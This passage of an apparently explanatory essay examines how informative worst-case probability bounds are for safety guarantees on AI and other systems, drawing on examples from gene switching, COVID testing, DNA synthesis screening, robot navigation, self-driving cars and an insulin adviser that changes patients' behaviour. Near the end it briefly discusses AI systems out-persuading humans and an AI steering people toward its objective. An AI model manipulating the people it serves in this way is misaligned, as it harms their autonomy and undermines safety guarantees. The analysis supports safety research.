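The long-run bound is informative if a laboratory has measured both rates to within 20%, but almost vacuous if it knows them only to within a factor of ten either way. The bound in every row is tighter after six minutes than in the long run, because the gene has had little time to switch.

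*On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* (2013) adapts the standard calculation for whole networks of reactions to give strict bounds on the smallest and largest probabilities over a continuous range of rate constants. The computing time grows no faster with the size of the problem than when the rates are known exactly.

The method works best for "mass-action" reactions, whose speed is proportional to a rate constant and to the amounts of the reacting molecules. The net flow of probability into a state then only rises or only falls as any one constant increases, so the flow is largest and smallest at the ends of that constant's range. With more complicated rate laws, the worst case can lie inside the range. Verifiers can therefore find the worst case for a cell efficiently if they know the reactions and their rate laws, and the width of the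 bounds depends mainly on how well researchers have measured the constants.

Unknown rates can also be linked. For instance, if one enzyme catalyzes two reactions, a more active enzyme speeds up both. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) keeps such links by making the rates depend on shared parameters. Its method draws parameter values from a prior distribution, calculates the probability of interest for each draw, and finds a region that should contain the result for a new draw with high probability. An implausible combination of rates therefore doesn't have to determine the bound. But the method needs a justified prior, and its result applies to a cell whose parameters are drawn at random from that prior, not to every cell in the range.

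Some of the width in a published bound may come from the calculation rather than from ignorance about the cell. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) deals with hybrid systems, such as a body connected to a pump, which combine gradual change with sudden switches. If the system has one random parameter with a known distribution and a bounded range, the algorithm computes an interval that contains the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The user can make this interval as narrow as they like by using more computation. More computation would not narrow the intervals for the gene, because they are already exact for the given ranges.

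### Early COVID-19 infections

By 6 April 2020, health services had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked out what the results implied about how many people had been infected.

If we assume nothing about the people who were not tested, any share of them could have been infected, so the interval for the whole population is at least as wide as the untested share, which was over 98% in all three places. As with Manski's earlier bounds on the effect of a treatment, one could conclude almost nothing from the records alone. Even a perfect test would have narrowed the interval very little, because nearly everyone's outcome was missing.

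Manski and Molinari then added assumptions they considered credible. They assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, since most places tested mainly people with symptoms or a known contact. If r is the share of tests that came back positive and m is the largest share of negative results that could be wrong, the upper bound becomes

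r + m(1 − r)

They also used the fact that the number of people who have ever been infected can't fall, which needs no special justification. So a lower bound for March also holds for April, and an upper bound for April also holds for March.

The resulting bounds for 6 April were 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% in New York and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy. The assumption about untested people roughly halved the interval in Illinois and Italy and shortened it by about a third in New York.

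The formula shows where the rest of the width comes from. With m = 0.4, the upper bound for Illinois corresponds to about 19.5% of tests being positive. Even if every test had been negative, the upper bound would still have been 40%, because up to 40% of the negatives might have been wrong. The same formula gives the effect of other assumptions:

| Assumption for Illinois | Share of people infected |
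|---|---|
| None about untested people | 0.1% to 99.8% |
| Untested people no more infected than tested people | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| Same, and at most 10% of negative results wrong | 0.1% to 28% |
| Untested people exactly as infected as tested people | 28% to 51.7% |

The assumption in the last row would be reasonable if health services had tested people at random, but Manski and Molinari reject it because testing was clearly not random. It raises the lower bound from 0.1% to 28%, so anyone who used it would have concluded that the epidemic was already very large.

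The credible bounds were far from vacuous, but they were too wide to separate an epidemic that had reached one person in a thousand from one that had reached half the population. An official deciding whether to close schools would have learned little from them. The bounds on the death rate were more useful. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died. Manski and Molinari put the death rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%, so even the upper bound was well below the rate among confirmed cases.

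They preferred these wide intervals to single estimates based on poorly justified assumptions. Their bounds also cover only what had already happened. A forecast would need assumptions about how the disease spreads and how people respond to it.

### Ruling out viral infection

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics of guaranteed safe AI whom Ammann answers, writes that "we should not expect provably-safe DNA synthesis machines", meaning machines that come with a proof that the DNA they make is harmless. He thinks predicting how a new virus will affect a person would require physically simulating the whole body. He points out that one of the most advanced cell simulations, from 2022, covered only twenty minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. The data needed to start a whole-body simulation don't exist.

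Ammann agrees that precise predictions, such as how often a patient will cough, would need an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But she argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof can address an easier question, such as whether a virus can enter human cells, which it must do to infect a person. A verifier could model whether every possible pair of viral protein and human cell-surface protein could let the virus in. Each pair involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone, whatever else is unknown about the body.

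This is an over-approximation because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous. Many such viruses would be harmless, and some would be useful. Gene therapies, for example, often use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so the check would flag them too. Ammann acknowledges that a test based on binding alone would also catch useful drugs. To reduce this problem, she suggests developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein.

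The reasoning is valid, but a sceptic could question several of its premises:

- **The list of human proteins has to be complete.** Proteins vary between people and between tissues, and one missing protein could make the conclusion false.
- **Pairs have to be enough.** If entry depended on several proteins acting together, checking them two at a time could miss it.
- **The model of each interaction must never miss a real case.** Suppose a screen makes 50,000 comparisons and each has a chance of up to one in a million of overlooking a route into the cell. With unknown dependence between the errors, the upper probability of at least one such error is 5%.
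- **The specification has to cover the harm that matters.** Dickson notes that genetic material can cause harm in more than one way, and a proof about viral entry covers only one of them.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that scientists can't yet explain around 40% of human RNA, and that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He was criticizing an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro replied in the comments under Ammann's post that they had never proposed an automatic test of whether DNA is safe. They assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and wanted a proof that a DNA synthesis machine could make only those sequences.

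Omohundro's approach over-approximates even more than Ammann's, since it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous, including those nobody has studied. But its proof needs only a model of the machine and its security. The board has to make the difficult biological judgement, which the proof does not verify.

Ammann has the stronger argument about simulation, because showing that a disease can't begin doesn't require predicting its course. But her check depends on assumptions about human biology that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds have good reason to doubt, and Ammann herself says that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. Until someone shows that those assumptions hold, the check might be a useful screen, but it would not give a guarantee.

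### Why some bounds are narrower than others

In the cases where worst-case bounds are informative, scientists understand the mechanism and can measure it. A chemist who knows a reaction's rate law can repeat an experiment to narrow the range of its rate constant. In April 2020, health services could have learned much more by testing people at random than by testing more people with symptoms, because tests of people with symptoms provide little information about everyone else. For viral entry, the main uncertainty is whether the list of possible mechanisms is complete, which is hard to quantify.

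How informative a bound is also depends on whether the process shrinks or magnifies errors. In the blood sugar model, suppose two patients start 50 mg/dL above normal with no extra insulin, and one recovers 30% faster than average and the other 30% more slowly. After three hours, both are within 1.5 mg/dL of normal, so the difference hardly matters. By contrast, an epidemic that starts with 100 cases and grows by between 10% and 20% a day reaches between about 195 and 358 cases after a week, and between about 1,700 and 23,700 after thirty days. A forecast for next week may therefore be useful even when a forecast for next month is not.

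Feedback makes the insulin bound less sensitive to the patient's parameters. Suppose a fixed dose lowers an average patient's blood sugar by 40 mg/dL. In a patient for whom insulin is three times as effective, the same dose might lower it by 120, enough to take a reading of 180 down to 60. A controller that keeps measuring can stop the pump when it detects the fall. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the design also has to allow for insulin already in the body. When Singh and colleagues tested a rival feedback controller on a patient with this sensitivity, blood sugar was below 70 for about 35% of the time.

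Runtime monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because a monitor can check the guarantee's assumptions. The commenter who called sound over-approximations risible argued that it would be pointless. But a sensor can show, for example, that blood sugar is rising faster than any meal allowed by the assumptions could explain, and the patient can then get help before serious harm occurs. A laboratory that screens DNA before making it might learn that its list of hazardous proteins was incomplete only after someone has been infected.

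## How informative are worst-case bounds on human behaviour?

Engineers who build robots and self-driving vehicles have a lot of practice at bounding what people will do. Their machines share corridors, crossings and motorways with people, so the planning software has to allow for where those people might be in a few seconds.

### Everywhere a person could be

The most cautious method uses a forward reachable set, which contains every position a person could occupy at a given future time. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. After t seconds, the pedestrian must be within a disc of radius 2t metres around the starting point. After three seconds, the disc has a radius of 6 m and covers 113 square metres. Limiting acceleration shrinks it only a little. If the pedestrian starts from rest and accelerates at no more than 4 m/s², they can still get 5.5 m away in three seconds.

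The matching credal set contains every distribution over the positions in the disc. If the robot's path stays clear of the disc at every moment, the upper probability of a collision is 0. If the path enters the disc, the bounds are 0 and 1, which is vacuous, so the planner can't distinguish a slightly risky path from a very risky one.

Many of a robot's useful paths enter the disc of positions a pedestrian could reach. In a corridor 4 m wide, a pedestrian in the middle could reach either wall within a second, so a robot can't plan to pass. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of a zebra crossing, where two approaching autonomous vehicles stop because one pedestrian's reachable set blocks their paths. It proposes building smaller sets from recorded movements, with a separate set for each mode of behaviour. These sets are sound only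 if the records cover what the pedestrian does next.

A slow robot moving at 0.3 m/s can't escape a pedestrian who chases it at 2 m/s, so no plan is safe forever. The robot's specification therefore has to be weaker. For instance, it could require only that the robot is standing still by the time anyone can touch it.

### The freezing robot

In a dense enough crowd, a planner may class every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studied it in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m, which takes 20 seconds at its top speed of 0.3 m/s. With 0.55 people per square metre, scattered at random, the discs described above would cover about 99.9% of the floor after one second.

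Trautman proves that better prediction isn't enough to solve this problem. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, but treated those paths as fixed, the paths of a growing crowd would eventually fill the room and leave no route. Any uncertainty about the paths takes up still more room. People get through crowds because they make room for each other, which a planner that treats paths as fixed doesn't account for. Even a small group walking shoulder to shoulder can therefore block the robot, although its members would have stepped aside.

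Trautman therefore built planners that predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, including their tendency to avoid one another:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, simpler model of people's goals | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

A run counted as unsafe if Trautman, who was monitoring the robot, stopped it because he thought a collision was imminent, so the figures depend partly on his judgement. The planner without cooperation often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough, so excessive caution made the robot more dangerous as well as less useful. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all of these planners were consistently unsafe.

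The planner without cooperation used people's most probable paths. A planner that avoided their full reachable sets would have had even fewer routes, because those sets also contain the improbable paths. The cooperative planners did better by assuming that people usually make room, although physics doesn't guarantee it. If someone didn't give way, they could correct their predictions as the robot got closer. Five years later, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reported that most navigation algorithms still did not model this joint avoidance.

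### Widening the forecast when it fails

Another approach starts with a narrow forecast and widens it when the person does something unexpected. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give each possible step a probability proportional to

e^(βQ)

where Q measures how well the step serves the person's presumed goal and β is the robot's confidence in its model. In their example of a person walking to a known place, Q is lower by 2 for a one-metre step directly away from the goal than for one directly towards it. With β = 10, the step away is therefore e^(−20) times as probable, or about 2 in a billion. With β = 0.05, it is about 90% as probable. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule. One step in the wrong direction nearly eliminates the high values, and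 the forecast spreads out.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone with a 1% limit on collision probability. In one test, the walkers went around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The drone that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to the walkers and took longer to arrive. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

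The 1% limit is much weaker than it sounds because the planner uses the highest collision probability at any one moment as its estimate for the whole flight. A flight with ten moments at 1% each would pass, although its overall collision probability could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to reduce the danger.

Low confidence also isn't the same as Knightian uncertainty. When β is near zero, the model predicts almost random steps, which tend to cancel out. After nine one-metre steps in random directions, a person is typically about 3 m from the start, whereas walking straight would take them 9 m away. The method therefore assumes that a departure from the model will become visible early enough for the robot to respond. It also assumes that people don't react to the drone, which was true of the recordings.

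In earlier demonstrations, slow computation limited this kind of forecast to slow robots and at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses a graphics processor to make 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Its robot moved among several people with different goals. The forecasts still depend on a list of possible goals and a short list of values for β. In the paper's worked example, one planner penalises a position only if the predicted probability of a collision there is at least 10%. This threshold is a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 in Dalrymple's sample specification, and it applies to a single moment.

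### Dropping improbable actions

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, combine a forecast with a reachable set. Their method drops every action whose probability is below a threshold δ, treats the rest as equally possible, and calculates everywhere the person could reach with them. At each future step, it also calculates how the person's action would change the robot's estimate of their goal, since that estimate affects which actions stay above the threshold.

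In one test of the new method, the robot's software wrongly assumed that the person was heading for one of two goals, when the person was walking between them to a third. The robot collided with the person when it used an ordinary Bayesian forecast, which gave the middle path too little probability. The new method kept that path in its set, and the robot went around the person. Experiments with a real wheeled robot and a human participant confirmed the result.

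The method's guarantee requires that the person take only actions that have a probability of at least δ given their true goal, and that the robot's estimate also give those actions a probability of at least δ. The robot's probabilities can therefore be wrong as long as they meet this threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much this can shrink the set. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a person's heading varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45°. Suppose the person has one distant goal and walks at 2 m/s. With δ = 0.2 per radian, the planner allows headings up to about 61° on either side of the goal. The area the person could reach after three seconds then falls from 113 square metres to about 23.

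However, the same model gives a 17% chance that a heading lies outside that range. To reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the planner would have to allow headings up to 175° on either side, almost the full circle. For a person this unpredictable, such a strict limit on that chance removes most of the benefit of excluding improbable actions.

Watching the person for longer may help. Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot would need to become 90% sure that someone was walking straight ahead, if it began 90% sure that the person was moving at random. It would need between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on how revealing the person's movements were. Until then, the robot would have to plan for both possibilities.

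### Assuming reasonable conduct

A car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway can't rule out a collision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, observe that a car could avoid such positions only by never leaving the car park. Their proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), guards against the worst reasonable conduct of other drivers rather than the worst possible. It follows the legal idea of a duty of care and aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one.

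For a car that follows another, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The last number, B, is the hardest braking it allows for from the car in front.

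Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². These values are only for illustration. The distance then depends on B:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36 m |
| 8 m/s² | 55 m |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| No limit | 111 m |

With no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to assume it could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. With a limit of 6 m/s², cars can drive much closer together, but if the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car may be 19 m too close to stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such limits, because a higher limit makes the model more likely to be true but the driving less useful. Safety engineers face the same trade-off when they set the width of any credal set.

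*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove that cars following the rules don't collide along the lane. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies similar assumptions directly to reachable sets, removing the movements of other cars that would break a traffic rule, such as overtaking where a sign forbids it. RSS remains in use, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving services that run partly outside the vehicle.

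If every driver obeys the rules of RSS, there are no collisions. If some don't, the cars that do are still guaranteed not to cause an accident, but any number of accidents can happen. Bounding the probability of harm would therefore also require an upper probability for bad driving, which is hard to establish for very rare behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against relying on test drives because showing that a car causes fewer than one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Showing that other drivers brake harder than B less than once in a billion hours would take a similar amount of data.

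### Margins from recorded errors

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors instead of assumptions about how people behave. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any program that predicts people's paths. The method compares the program's predictions with recorded paths, then draws a region around each new prediction that is large enough to contain the true position with a probability the user chooses. The paper demonstrates the method at a simulated junction full of pedestrians.

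As with the insulin records, a region that fails at most once in 10,000 times requires at least 9,999 recorded paths. If the planner looks 20 steps ahead and divides the permitted failures evenly among the steps, it needs at least 199,999 paths. With exactly that many, the margin at each step is the largest recorded error, so one pedestrian who moved unusually could make every region very large.

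The method also requires the next pedestrian to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Regions based on data from commuters might fail for children leaving a school. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a version that adjusts its regions as new observations arrive. Such methods can control the share of misses over a long period, but they don't limit the chance of a miss at a particular moment, such as when a child runs into the road.

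*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal regions at several confidence levels to find the fastest route that meets a chosen level of safety. Like the faster forecasts from Lu and colleagues, this makes planning among people more practical, but the guarantees still depend on records or on a model of people's goals.

### From movement to decisions

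A reachable set is sound because the limit on how fast people can move holds for everyone, whatever they want or believe. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for choices and beliefs. A pedestrian 6 m away can't touch the robot within a second, but a patient who trusts the insulin adviser at breakfast may talk to a friend and decide by lunch to stop taking insulin. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two beliefs, so it is unclear what a limit on how fast beliefs can change would mean.

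A sound set for the patient's decisions may therefore have to allow any probability for each behaviour on the list. The bound on harm is then vacuous unless the model limits what can happen after a bad decision, as it did in the first insulin example.

Engineers can sometimes limit the harm a person's decisions can cause. An insulin pump that can't deliver more than a fixed dose per hour limits the harm a patient can do with it, whatever their reasons. But the patient can still inject more insulin with a syringe.

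The methods for shrinking a reachable set are harder to apply to the insulin adviser. Fisac and colleagues measured a walker's position about 235 times a second, so their software could detect a change of direction almost at once. The insulin adviser might get data only once a day on whether the patient followed its advice, so a change in the patient's habits could go undetected for months. The methods also require a formula for the person's goal, which is much easier to write for someone crossing a room than for someone managing an illness.

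It is easy to write down an assumption that patients behave reasonably, for instance that nobody deliberately takes a double dose. But a certificate based on that assumption wouldn't cover the patients who do, and they may be the ones who most need protection. Traffic law and court decisions help define what is reasonable for road users, but many conversations with an AI have no such rules.

### Total demand for electricity

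Bounds on human behaviour can be much tighter when the harm depends on a total, as Ammann argued for power grids. Suppose a substation serves 10,000 homes, each with a main fuse that limits it to 20 kW (these numbers are invented too). Total demand can't exceed 200 MW, whatever anyone decides. This limit is as sound as the one on a pedestrian's speed, but building a substation for 200 MW would be very wasteful if people never use more than a small part of that.

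Past records can supply a better bound. Suppose they show that in given weather, each home's expected use at the evening peak is at most 2 kW, and that the substation can carry 25 MW, or 2.5 kW per home. For a single home, the upper probability of using 2.5 kW or more is 80%, by Markov's inequality. For all the homes together, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits the probability that average use reaches 2.5 kW to

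e^(−2nt²/c²)

where n is the number of homes, t is the margin above the expected use and c is the most one home can use. With n = 10,000, t = 0.5 and c = 20, this is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

This is a worst-case bound over a very large credal set. The set includes every pattern of use in each home that respects the fuse and the limit on expected use, and the bound is still well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. The operator can't learn from averaging where below 2 kW the expected use lies, but needs to know only the upper end. The homes don't have to be independent, as long as each home's expected use stays at or below 2 kW whatever the other homes are using.

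If nothing is known about how the homes' use is related, the upper probability of an overload returns to 80%, the same as for one home. For example, suppose 4,000 of the homes have electric cars that charge at 7 kW, and a single app starts all the chargers in the same minute because electricity has just become cheaper. The cars alone would then draw 28 MW, and records from before the app existed would contain no sign of this.

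## What if people change their behaviour in response to the AI?

An insulin adviser could make its own safety records out of date, much as the charging app did with the records of electricity demand. The proved bound of 0.0178 a day assumes that users depart from the advice on 5% to 30% of days. Suppose this range came from patients who got their doses from a nurse, and that it was correct for them. Once they have the adviser, they expect it to make up for a skipped meal, and they depart from its advice on 60% of days. With the other two probabilities at their upper ends, the daily probability of a severe episode becomes

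0.4 × 0.004 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0316

This is almost twice the proved bound and exceeds the 2% limit. The proof is correct, but the verifier checked the adviser against a fixed set, a credal set that the developers choose before deployment and that doesn't depend on what the AI does. The patients' true behaviour was in that set until the adviser was deployed. More data from patients without the adviser would have made the developers more confident in the range, but the range still wouldn't have covered how patients behaved after deployment.

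Some reactions are harmless. If the adviser made patients more careful and departures fell to 2% of days, the truth would again lie outside the set, but the probability of harm would be below the bound. The developers only need to allow for reactions that make harm more likely.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. Governments were using statistical models of the past to choose new policies, but the patterns in those models depended on what people had expected under the old policies. For example, past data might show low unemployment whenever inflation was high. If a government then raises inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers may expect this and adjust prices and wages, so unemployment stays the same. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and knowledge instead,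 since a new policy is less likely to change those. This is hard to do here, because modellers turned to credal sets when they couldn't write such a model of a person.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, formulate the problem mathematically for machine learning. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, θ stands for the settings of a deployed model and D(θ) for the distribution of behaviour that results from deploying it. Retraining the model on fresh data changes θ, which changes D(θ), so the model may then need retraining again.

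Whether this ever settles down depends on how strongly people react. The map D is ε-sensitive if changing the settings by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance, measured by Wasserstein distance. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss function (the measure of prediction error) and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. For squared error, γ/β is 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there is no guarantee of convergence if this condition or either assumption about the loss fails, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) still relies on the same condition.

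A model can be stable under retraining and still be dangerous. Suppose the adviser forecasts the share θ of days on which patients will depart from its advice. A higher forecast makes the adviser hedge more, so patients take it less seriously and depart on a share 0.15 + 0.75θ of days. Here ε is 0.75, so retraining converges. If the first forecast is 15%, patients depart on 26% of days. After retraining on that figure, they depart on 35%, then 41%, then 46%, and the share approaches 60%. At 60% the forecast is right and retraining changes nothing, but the worst-case probability of harm is 3.16% a day, having passed 2% after the second retraining.

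Perdomo and colleagues show that when people react weakly, a stable model is close to the best one, meaning the model with the smallest loss on the behaviour it causes. Their bound on the gap grows with ε. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which retraining converges to the model for which this loss is largest.

If people react abruptly, retraining may never converge. Suppose the adviser sends warnings only when it predicts that patients won't follow its advice, and that all patients follow the advice when warned and none do otherwise. After retraining, the adviser predicts that patients will follow the advice, so it stops sending warnings. Patients then stop following the advice, and the next version sends warnings again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates endlessly in the same way.

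The theory also assumes that people behave the same way whenever the same model is deployed. This assumption would fail for patients who trust the adviser in the first month and grow careless by the sixth.

### Sets that move with the model

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start from a best guess at the map and surround each D(θ) with a Kullback-Leibler ball, which is a set of distributions close to it. If the true map stays inside these balls, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss for every model. When the loss is 1 for a harmful outcome and 0 otherwise, the bound has the same form as the guarantee for a credal set, except that the set depends on which model the developers deploy.

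The worst case for a given model is fairly easy to compute, because Xue and Sun reduce the search over all distributions in a ball to a search over one extra number. Choosing the ball's radius is harder. If the best guess is that patients will depart on 30% of days, a radius of 0.01 allows for up to about 37%. Including 60% would require a radius of about 0.19.

Kullback-Leibler balls still exclude any outcome that has zero probability under the best guess. This is a bigger problem after deployment, because an AI can cause unprecedented behaviour, such as a patient asking the adviser to approve a skipped injection. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) builds a Wasserstein ball around data collected under the deployed model. This ball can include new behaviour if the modellers have listed it as an outcome. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*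 (2024) extends the definitions of stable and best models to a broader family of sets that depend on the decision.

### Evidence that people react

Self-driving cars provide some of the most direct evidence. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings from Waymo's cars to study how closely human drivers cut in ahead of other vehicles. They found 706 cases in front of a Waymo car and 3,172 in front of a car with a human driver:

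| Cut-ins | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Suppose engineers had built a fixed credal set from traffic between human drivers, with upper limits of 55% on the share of gaps under 10 m and 15% on the share under 5 m. For the Waymo cars, the first limit would have been false, but the second would have held. So when people react to automation, one limit in a credal set can fail while another still holds.

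The exact figures should be read with some caution. Cut-ins in front of the Waymo cars happened at higher speeds, though Alhuraish and colleagues still found a difference of 1.7 m when they compared cases at similar speeds. They also report that the smallest distance during the manoeuvre had a median of 12.1 m for the Waymo cars. By their definitions, this can't be larger than the median gap at the start, but it is, so at least one of the measurements must be wrong or differ from its description.

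There are two proposed explanations for why people drive differently around a self-driving car. They may exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. The second explanation is less worrying, but either change in behaviour would invalidate a credal set built from data on human-driven traffic.

Some drivers appear to react to what they believe about a car rather than to how it moves. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a finding that people drove differently around automated vehicles only when they could recognise them by sight. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several studies in which drivers followed automated vehicles more closely, and one that attributed such reactions to trust in the technology. If so, a carmaker could change how people behave around its cars by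 changing a logo, without changing the software.

Not everyone becomes bolder. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), all the participants who noticed that some vehicles drove differently changed their own driving, and some kept a greater distance. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm, but can quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. An AI adviser's first visible error might therefore change patients' behaviour more than months of good advice.

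Nobody yet has good evidence on how these reactions develop over years. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that few traffic models represent how drivers and automated vehicles adapt to each other, and that no large-scale, long-term data on this exist.

An AI that tries to change people's minds can have larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved the ratings 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than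 the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people. The best of them shifted opinions by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI did on average. A credal set with a range based on how people respond to the most persuasive of these humans would have excluded the AI's average effect. The study mostly measured opinions about public policy, straight after a conversation, so its figures can't be applied to decisions about insulin. But they make it hard to assume that patients will respond to an AI as they respond to a nurse.

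### Four kinds of reaction

People may ignore the AI, respond to its individual actions, or respond to its whole policy. The AI may also steer them by searching for actions that produce responses that suit its objective.

A policy-dependent set is a credal set for human behaviour that varies with what the AI does. It can have a separate set of distributions for each possible history and next action, or one for each whole policy.

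| What happens | Fixed set | Indexed by history and action | Indexed by policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ignore the AI | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| People respond to its actions | Only if wide enough for every action | Covers it | Covers it |
| People respond to its whole policy | Only if wide enough for every policy | Only if wide enough for every policy | Covers it |
| The AI steers people | Only if true whatever the AI does | Only if true for every output the AI could find | Only if true for every policy the AI could find |

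"Covers it" means that this type of set can express the reaction. Somebody still has to get the contents right.

To see what each costs in width, suppose the adviser can send either one reminder a day or repeated alarms. After a reminder, patients depart from the advice with probability at most 0.3. On a day of repeated alarms, they get annoyed and the limit is 0.6. Compare an adviser that never sends repeated alarms with one that sends them on a randomly chosen tenth of days:

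| Type of set | Upper bound, reminders only | Upper bound, alarms on a tenth of days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |
| Indexed by history and action | 0.0178 | 0.0192 |
| Indexed by policy | 0.0178 | 0.0316 |

The fixed set has to allow for annoyed patients every day, so neither adviser meets the 2% limit. Indexing the set by action lets both meet it. The last row describes patients who read in reviews that the adviser sometimes sends repeated alarms, and who mute it from the start. They depart with probability up to 0.6 even on days with a single reminder, so the figure of 0.0192 is wrong for them.

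The formal definition of a world model from Dalrymple and colleagues allows for responses to actions, because it gives a set of distributions for each state and action. The simplest form of an infra-Bayesian causal law also allows for them, and its sets can depend on the history too. If an alarm last week makes patients careless today, the set for today can be wider. Modellers can still find the worst case by working backwards from the last day, but they have to keep track of everything in the past that affects people. With two possible messages and two possible responses a day, there are about 10^18 possible histories after thirty days, so modellers have to summarise them in far fewer states.

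This is not enough to model people who respond to the AI's whole policy. Even in the general form of a causal law, where each policy has its own credal set, the sets are built from environments that react only to what the AI has done so far. Two AI advisers that have sent the same messages so far therefore face the same possible reactions, even if one has much worse reviews.

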